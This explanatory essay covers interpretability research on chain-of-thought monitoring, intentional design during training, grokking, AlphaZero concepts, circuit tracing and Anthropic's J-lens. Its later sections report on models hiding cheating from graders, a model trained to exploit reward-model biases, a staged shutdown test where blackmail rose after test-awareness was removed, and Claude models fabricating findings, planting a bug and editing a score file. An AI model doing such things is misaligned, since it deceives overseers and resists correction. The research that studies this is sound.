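Developers have accepted a constraint on training to preserve legibility, although it concerns a model's text and not its weights. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed automated monitors that read these steps and flag signs of harmful intent. The steps may reveal such intent because developers have rewarded only the answers, and not the steps, for looking acceptable.

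This depends on how developers run reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the chain of thought and marks down any mention of cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may only stop mentioning it. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under one of these guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. A developer who follows it loses one way to correct bad reasoning but has a better chance of seeing it.

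Keeping to such a rule has proved difficult. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its past training runs, including 1.5 per cent of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8 per cent of the training episodes for three of its models. The reviewer thought the damage was probably small. He also noted that rewarding a model's answers can also change its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to preserve it.

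The precedent shows that a company can restrict training to keep something readable to people, even before anyone has proved that the restriction prevents harm. But this restriction requires little compute, since it only removes some text from the grader's input. An architectural constraint could increase the compute needed for every training step and every answer.

Another way to keep reasoning visible is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that such a model can match a bigger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation per answer, which the company calls a "monitorability tax". In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without writing anything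 down. They expect monitoring through chains of thought to become harder as models become more intelligent.

To prevent this, a developer might have to turn down an architecture that makes its models more capable, a much larger sacrifice than hiding text from a grader. The issue had already come up in September 2026, when safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasoned less in visible text. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

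### Changing what a model learns

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the start-up Goodfire proposes another way to influence how developers make models. It would use interpretability tools during training to control what a model learns from each example. This "intentional design" does not change the architecture, and Goodfire expects most of the early benefits to come after pretraining, when the model has already formed most of its concepts.

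One of its examples is a text that solves mathematical problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the style. To separate them, Goodfire starts from the gradient, which records how a small change in each activation would affect the loss. It then gives each feature of a sparse autoencoder a score, which can be written as

sᵢ = average over tokens t of fᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

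Here fᵢ(t) is the strength of feature i at token t, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and g(t) is the gradient. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would reduce the loss, so training tends to strengthen it. Suppose a pirate-speech feature has strengths of 2 and 1 at two tokens, and the dot products of its direction with the gradient are −0.3 and −0.1. Its score is (−0.6 − 0.1)/2, or −0.35. A person or another model can read the labels of the features with large scores and decide which of these changes to keep.

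Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn the style. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this by working with the training process instead of against it. For example, Goodfire trained a model to make fewer false statements by rewarding the model according to a probe, a small detector that reads a model's activations. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so training could change the text the copy received but not how the copy represented it. Goodfire reports that the probe still detected false statements after billions of tokens of training.

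The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the old objection that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually ruins it. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model blocks one way of fooling it, but the model could still learn to write false statements that the probe misses, which would also undermine auditing. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That would help only if the two sets miss different things, and many current tools detect the same kind of thing, directions in a model's activations.

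Developers and investors have nevertheless taken an interest. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, and describes intentional design as a complement to reverse engineering. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that during the talks Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in one Goodfire researcher's work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire then became one of OpenAI's four assessors, assigned to help monitor and debug training runs.

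Goodfire's proposal is easier to accept than a new architecture because the developer can keep its dense model and hardware. The proposal relies on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which came out of reverse engineering. Its success so far shows that interpretability researchers can gain influence over training, though by asking for something other than a transparent network.

### Have researchers asked?

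No company turned down a readable design in these episodes, but that is only weak evidence that companies are open to one, since such a refusal would rarely become public. In the best-documented attempt, SoLU, the final version performed almost as well as a standard model, but its inventors came to doubt that it solved the problem, so no one at Anthropic had to decide whether a real gain in readability was worth a moderate loss in performance.

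Outside researchers can do little about their lack of influence over architecture until a developer invites them in or a regulator gives them a say. The influence of researchers inside the laboratories depends a good deal on what they ask for. A sparse model that needs a hundred times as much compute is not a serious candidate for production. The sparse attention that Draye and colleagues added to OLMo is more realistic because it has only a small effect on the loss. If training compute grows fivefold a year, about two months of growth would make up for that effect.

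Developers have recently accepted delays for safety. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some internal training, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases. An interpretability team could reasonably ask such a company for two months of compute to change a model's architecture. The team would have to show that the change helps people find dangerous behaviour they would otherwise miss. Sparse attention, which leaves the features in superposition, has not yet met that standard.

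## What can people learn from abstractions that networks discovered?

Even if a transparent model matched its rivals and a developer agreed to train it, some defenders of reverse engineering would still prefer to let a network learn freely and then look inside. In their view, training may find useful concepts that nobody thought to build in, and a model confined to concepts people already have could never learn them.

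### Using a network as a microscope

Olah's microscope AI is the most ambitious version of this hope. As *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes it, people would train a model to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then decide for themselves what to do with the knowledge. In the post's example, someone could use these tools to extract the knowledge of languages that Google Translate relies on, instead of just getting translations from it.

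Olah doubted that microscopes would be competitive. He mostly agreed with the writer Gwern's argument, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems that act have the advantage. A microscope also takes time to use because a person must understand each finding before anyone can apply it. In a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he called the microscope harder to achieve than an AI that acts or gives advice, though he found the idea beautiful. He said he had already learned a lot from models, but gave only the modest example of how to classify dogs.

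Olah's doubt matters more for safety than for science. A developer who replaced its agents with microscopes would probably fall behind rivals who didn't. But a biologist who wants to learn something from a model only needs the microscope to work better than other ways of learning it. So his doubt doesn't rule out the scientific hope, as long as people can learn something new by looking inside a network.

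### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is a small network that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

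A clock poses the same problem with 12 in place of 113. On a clock, 8 + 7 is 3. If each hour is 30 degrees, 8 lies at 240 degrees and 7 at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. The network does not add the angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

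cos(240° + 210°) = cos 240° × cos 210° − sin 240° × sin 210° ≈ 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(240° + 210°) = sin 240° × cos 210° + cos 240° × sin 210° = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

An angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. The network doesn't need to check whether the sum has passed 12, because sines and cosines repeat after every full turn.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the clock, 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score about 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network solves this problem by using five circles, on which the numbers advance at different rates.

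Two circles are enough to show why this helps. Suppose each hour on the second circle is 150 degrees. On that circle, the right answer still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2, while 2 and 4 get 0. The next-highest total is 1, for answers 1 and 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies (the rates at which numbers advance around the circles) made the network's predictions considerably worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas, each based on a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. This is a demanding test, because bad formulas would have corrupted most of the layer.

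The network had learned an algorithm that the researchers did not build in, but the mathematics was not new. The identities are centuries old, and a programmer can do the same task more simply by subtracting 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more. A designer who built that rule into the network would have lost no performance.

People did learn something about training. Networks like this one "grok": they answer the training examples perfectly early on but fail on new ones until much later, when they improve abruptly. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage. It took shape between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the training data, while the network still answered new pairs poorly. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and performance on new pairs jumped. The ability seemed to appear suddenly but had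 been developing for thousands of steps, which is encouraging for anyone worried about models that acquire dangerous abilities without warning. However, the measurements apply only to this task, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

Other networks have since learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that did modular addition with pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism. It also mentions that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The circle therefore seems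 to reflect something general about the problem, while the choice of five frequencies reflects one network's training. Someone using a network as a microscope would need to study more than one to tell these apart.

Once people understand an abstraction, they can also use it to design networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose architecture restricts them to this kind of geometry from the start. The researchers expected these networks to skip the long period of memorisation. If this works, people will have used what they learned from reverse engineering one network to design another, much as Olah hoped in 2019.

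### Do concepts become alien?

People can already do modular addition. A microscope would be most valuable for a model that has learned things people don't know, but such a model may also be the hardest to read. Olah drew a conjectured curve in which readability falls after the simplest networks, rises as concepts get crisper, and falls again beyond human level.

Olah's evidence for the rising part of the curve was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. Two networks can't establish a trend, and these two don't fit well with his explanation that weaker models lack the capacity for clear concepts. InceptionV1 has only about 7 million parameters, while AlexNet has about 60 million. But InceptionV1 has more layers, and perhaps depth is the kind of capacity that matters.

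In the 2021 interview, Olah described CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Some of its neurons were far more abstract than any he had seen in earlier vision models. One responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the words "lemon" and "banana". Another responded to alarm clocks, early times of day and pancakes, all of which relate to morning.

These neurons fit the idea that better models have better concepts, but they also show why the curve is hard to test. Someone without the concept of morning would call a neuron that responds to clocks and pancakes polysemantic. An unfamiliar concept and a confused mixture can look the same to a person, so a drop in readability doesn't show which one a network has learned. For the same reason, Anthropic's blinded test of neurons in 2022, which found no clear trend in readability with size in ordinary language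 models, can't confirm or rule out the curve.

Hubinger, who wrote the 2019 post, thought the final fall in interpretability would happen only because the reader was an unaided human. If AI systems assisted the reader, he thought it plausible that interpretability would keep rising or at least level off.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, gave researchers a chance to study chess knowledge beyond human level. It learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside the network.

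The team used linear probes, which predict a concept from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. They took positions from human games and calculated the value of each concept, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They trained a probe on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions and tested it on others. Each layer had 16,384 activations, but the training favoured probes that used only a few of them, to keep the probe from learning complicated relationships itself. For comparison, the team also trained some probes on the bare board position and others to predict random numbers.

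Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scores positions with a formula written by people. The team added 116 of their own. They scored each probe by r², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on in well-trained networks. The probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The probes failed on some concepts, many of them involving pawns, though a probe that uses few activations may be poorly suited to concepts spread over many pieces.

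AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, yet it represents much of what people know about the game. This is evidence against the bleakest reading of Olah's conjecture, that a system's concepts stop being human once it passes human level. But AlphaZero's superhuman play comes from the network and the search together, so the network may not need superhuman concepts. Probes can also find only the concepts that researchers test for, so they would have missed any concepts unfamiliar to people, even if these made up half of AlphaZero's concepts.

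After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material balance became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. The network might have moved to a different way of valuing pieces, as analysts of its games had suggested. But McGrath and colleagues note that a layer may also use information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Their most instructive result came from positions where a human concept, Stockfish's score, fitted AlphaZero badly. They examined the positions where a probe's prediction of that score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before applying its scoring formula, so the formula doesn't need to account for them. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look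 ahead a little. The probe had apparently picked up this information, although it was trained only to predict Stockfish's score.

### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that chess players did not already have. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. By the standard formula, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, so a concept that separates them probably emerged late in training.

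For each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines its search had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the chosen line scored higher than the alternatives at every step, using as few activations as possible. Such a direction might represent the reason for the choice or just a peculiarity of one position, so each candidate had to pass two tests.

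In one test, Schut and colleagues tried to teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that best illustrated the concept. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. The student learned more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This part of the procedure eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Many of those were probably familiar or applied to only one position, so the figure doesn't measure how many were too alien to teach.

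The other test was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but not that it is new to people, since a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in human play.

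Four leading grandmasters then each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
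|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, but they thought the long-term queen sacrifice might be new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved accepting a loss of material in return for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for this concept before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

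A rise from 13 to 24 correct answers is more than chance would usually produce if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, but the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned what AlphaZero's moves tend to look like without learning the particular concepts. The researchers also trained the student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games to rule this out for the network. They don't describe a similar comparison for the grandmasters, so it is hard to say how much the concepts helped.

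The researchers also taught the grandmasters only through moves, without translating any direction in the network into words or a rule. They used the network's activations to choose which positions to show, and the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what those positions had in common. Chess players had been learning from AlphaZero's published games in much the same way for years. The experiment is good evidence that top players can learn from a stronger system, but weaker evidence that looking inside the system taught them something they could not have learned from its games.

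Even so, the work with the student network suggests how researchers could get around the problem with Olah's curve and separate concepts that are alien but real from those that are confused. If a direction helps another network choose better moves in positions that network has not seen, the direction probably represents something useful, whether or not a person can recognise it.

### When the method shapes the concept

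In biology, researchers have fewer ways to check their findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) studied p-IgGen, a small language model that generates antibody sequences. Antibodies are proteins that recognise invaders such as viruses, and the body assembles their genes from a stock of interchangeable segments.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and found features that corresponded to particular gene segments and to the loops that an antibody uses to bind its target. The features for one of these loops were active mostly on that loop, while the neurons most closely associated with it were active throughout the sequence. A simple classifier could identify the loops with 99 per cent accuracy from the autoencoder's features, compared with 98 per cent from the model's own activations.

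They then tried to steer the model toward writing antibodies with a chosen gene segment by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. A feature that closely matched a gene segment did not necessarily control whether the model used that segment. Features from another kind of autoencoder, which learns its entries in order of importance, steered the model more reliably, but their activity patterns were more complicated and harder to interpret. The researchers saw similar results in two other antibody models.

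Two methods had therefore extracted different features from the same model, each set useful for a different purpose. Training may explain part of the difference, because the ordered autoencoder for p-IgGen had a quarter as many entries and was trained on 100,000 sequences instead of 1.8 million. But someone who had seen only one set might have taken it for the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues had already shown, using a small transformer whose true units were known, that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a layer well from the wrong directions. In chess, too, Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept was a single direction involving few activations, so they could find only concepts of that kind.

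Haque and colleagues checked their features against known gene labels and the model's output, and did no laboratory experiments. This was enough for their purpose because biologists already knew about the loops and the gene segments. The work shows that a model trained only on sequences can recover real biology, but it doesn't add to what biologists know.

A feature that matched nothing known would be more exciting but much harder to trust. People can check the trigonometry of modular addition by hand, and a strong engine can test a chess idea within minutes. But a new biological concept remains a hypothesis until experiments on real molecules or cells support it, because it could reflect a bias in the data or the extraction method.

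### Would a transparent network discover less?

If networks can discover useful abstractions, that is a strong objection to designs that limit a model to concepts chosen by people, but a much weaker objection to general constraints such as sparsity, which still let a model learn its own concepts. OpenAI's sparse model learned its own method for recognising nested lists, and Steerling-8B learned about 100,000 concepts that nobody had named.

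A limit on nonzero weights also doesn't necessarily rule out something like the addition circles. Five circles require a sine and a cosine each, or ten values for every number from 0 to 112, which makes 1,130 weights. The corresponding matrix in Nanda and colleagues' network has 14,464. If only one weight in ten could be nonzero, the circles would still fit. If the limit were one in 1,000, the designer would have to make the network much wider. This calculation doesn't show whether training would find the circles under either limit.

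A sparse network might still miss valuable concepts because it is less capable for the same amount of compute. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues selected came from positions where a version of AlphaZero only 75 points weaker chose a different move from the stronger one. A transparent chess network weaker by a similar margin might not have learned them. This is the argument about competitiveness again, since there would be no obvious reason to expect fewer discoveries from a sparse network that could play as well as AlphaZero.

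People can also miss what a dense network has discovered, because the network may keep a concept in superposition, where an extraction method misses or distorts it. A sparse network that learned fewer concepts could therefore still teach people more, if they could extract more of those concepts intact. Researchers could test this in chess by training a sparse network and a dense one to the same strength, extracting concepts from both, and teaching them to players of similar ability. A control group would need to study random positions from the same networks' games, to show whether extracting concepts had helped at all.

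## What has reverse engineering of large trained models delivered?

Commercial language models matter most for safety, but explanations of them are harder to check than explanations of networks that play chess or do modular addition. In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published two papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company was then selling. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method for tracing a model's computation, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it.

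Reverse engineering could help safety by finding a signal, something inside the model that accompanies a kind of behaviour. For instance, a pattern of activations might appear whenever a user asks for help with a crime. A signal can be useful even if nobody knows how the model works. An explanation has to cover the steps the model takes from input to answer. Only an explanation of the whole model could rule out a dangerous mechanism that nobody had thought to look for.

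### Tracing one answer

The Anthropic method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led a model from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen and colleagues make it as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that imitates the model's feedforward layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of that feedforward layer and of every later one. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once.
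2. They substitute these features for the feedforward neurons, which gives them a "replacement model". The attention layers stay as they were.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from the others, and the numbers that the normalisation layers divide by.
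4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and discard the parts of the graph that matter least. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
5. They group related features by hand and test the diagram by changing those features in the original model.

After the third step, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

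A = a × w

where a is the activation of s, and w is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t on this prompt. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a feature for capitals has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, so the graph gives Texas most of the credit.

The corrections make the replacement model's output on this prompt identical to the original's. They are defined to do so, as is the leftover part in Steerling-8B, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Without corrections, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku,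 a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". The graph had one path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin", and another directly from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. The original model produced other state capitals when the researchers suppressed its Dallas features, and "Sacramento" when they replaced its Texas features with features for California.

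For 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

Ameisen and colleagues also used arithmetic to check their labels, since they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing a sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a 6 and a 9 in the inputs. They expected labelling to be much harder for the many slightly different features involved in refusals, where nobody can run every case.

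A more direct test for safety used a model trained to have a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from reward models (the models that score answers during training) by exploiting their known biases. One bias was to give recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found features for reward-model biases that were active in every conversation with a user, even unrelated ones. These features raised the model's own score for the word "chocolate" only weakly, and features for recipes in general raised it more. But suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who examined only the bias features would have found a real cause of the behaviour but missed the larger one.

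### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a rough judgement by the method's inventors about prompts they chose themselves, so it isn't a success rate for prompts in general. Even in the successful cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

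The most serious omission is how the model computes its attention patterns. The method freezes these patterns, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option that responds to text after a "(b)". It left out the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct. They found that this omission made the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

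Unusual inputs cause a different problem. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malicious software, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were corrections, which nobody can interpret. The researchers therefore could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often use strange inputs, so the graphs may fail in the cases where an auditor most needs them.

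The graphs also normally include only active features, although a model's behavior can depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people or facts suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone, a researcher needs to know what turned off the features for being unable to answer, and so has to suspect their role before drawing the graph.

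The transcoder's features also do not form the complete list that a safety claim would need. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders split the word into more specific features, so the list depends partly on the transcoder's size.

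The interventions provide evidence, but they are coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also compared the corrected replacement model with the original more systematically, by making the same change to the activations in both. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The replacement model can therefore give the right answer while computing it differently from the original.

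Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computation in a safety audit, and that finding no problem should change an auditor's mind only modestly. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a method detects a quarter of dangerous models without false alarms. After a clean result, the chance is 0.075/0.975, or about 7.7 per cent. With a method that detects 95 per cent of dangerous models, it would be about 0.6 per cent. (The quarter here is an invented detection rate, not the researchers' figure for prompts.)

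Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features and circuits.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look only for concepts that the model could put into words, instead of trying to break all of its activations into features.

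The researchers measured how a small change at one layer to a token's list of numbers, through which a transformer's layers communicate, affects the final lists for that token and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list at the chosen layer, h_final is the list after the last layer, and J is a matrix. The averaging matters because the effect on a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency with the way it happens to use a concept on that prompt. To read the activations h on a new prompt, the researchers calculate

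lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm is the model's usual normalisation and W is the matrix that turns the final list into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activations lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

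The lens captures only a small part of the activations, but that part is important for this kind of reasoning. The researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part built from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Swapping the word part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the word part, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent.

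The model does other processing without using these word directions. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers therefore acknowledge that misbehaviour might not appear in the lens if the model has practised it enough.

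The result most relevant to safety comes from a staged test in which an AI assistant reads a company's email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As Sonnet 4.5 read them, words such as "leverage" and "survival" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test.

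The researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and 26 similar tokens and reran the test 30 times on each of six prompts. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In the altered runs, the model reasoned about the shutdown as a real threat, which suggests that the edit did more than confuse it. In most of them, it still refused on ethical grounds to blackmail anyone.

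The commercial dense model did not resort to blackmail in any of 180 runs, and an auditor who looked only at its actions might have trusted that figure too much. The researchers changed the model's activations and found that its good behaviour depended partly on treating the scenario as a test, which the runs alone had not shown.

The words in the lens still need careful interpretation. Just before the model began its answer, they included "threatening", "assassination" and "murder", yet the unaltered model never attempted blackmail. A monitor that treated these words as a sign of intent would have raised false alarms. The lens also has no single entry for a concept that takes more than one token to name, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. The lens can reveal a step in the model's reasoning, but researchers need other methods to find out how the layers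 computed it.

### Reading the transcripts of an audit

Anthropic audits its models before release and publishes the results with each model in a document called a system card. In one episode described in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, an auditing agent told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up interpretability research. The auditor returned fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 did not mention these results and instead described progress in interpretability that it had made up.

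*Verbalizable Representations* applied the J-lens to a point inside the invented results and found "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This supports the explanation that the model took the results it had read for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text that it reads. Someone who had only the transcript might suspect the model of hiding bad news about its developer instead. The words don't explain why the model invented good news.

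The paper also examines transcripts from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model switched to this plan, and "fake" appeared before any word about deception in the model's own text. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as it wrote the false values.

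These readings could help an auditor decide where to look in a long transcript and how to interpret what is there. But a careful reader of the whole transcript could also have noticed the planted bug or the edited scores, so the cases are weaker evidence that the lens would catch misconduct that leaves no trace in the text. They also do not show that anyone has ever held back a release because of a reading.

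The researchers came closer to testing this with two models that had picked up hidden flaws in training. On ordinary prompts, the lens listed "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to please reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one inclined to write malicious code. But the researchers already knew about the flaws, so they knew which words to treat as signs of them. An auditor with a new model would have to notice such words among many harmless ones.

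### When simple detectors do better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team meanwhile gave a lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, the tool that Bricken and colleagues had adopted in 2023. The team did so partly because of a result that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025. They tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike those used in training, since a detector has to cope with new kinds of misuse. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which take little compute to train.

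An autoencoder can do worse than a probe on the original activations because it discards information. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 1 along some direction in the activations. If the autoencoder keeps only its strongest features, its reconstruction might preserve 0.6 of that difference, while the probe can use all of it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried other applications, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out autoencoders being useful for other tasks.

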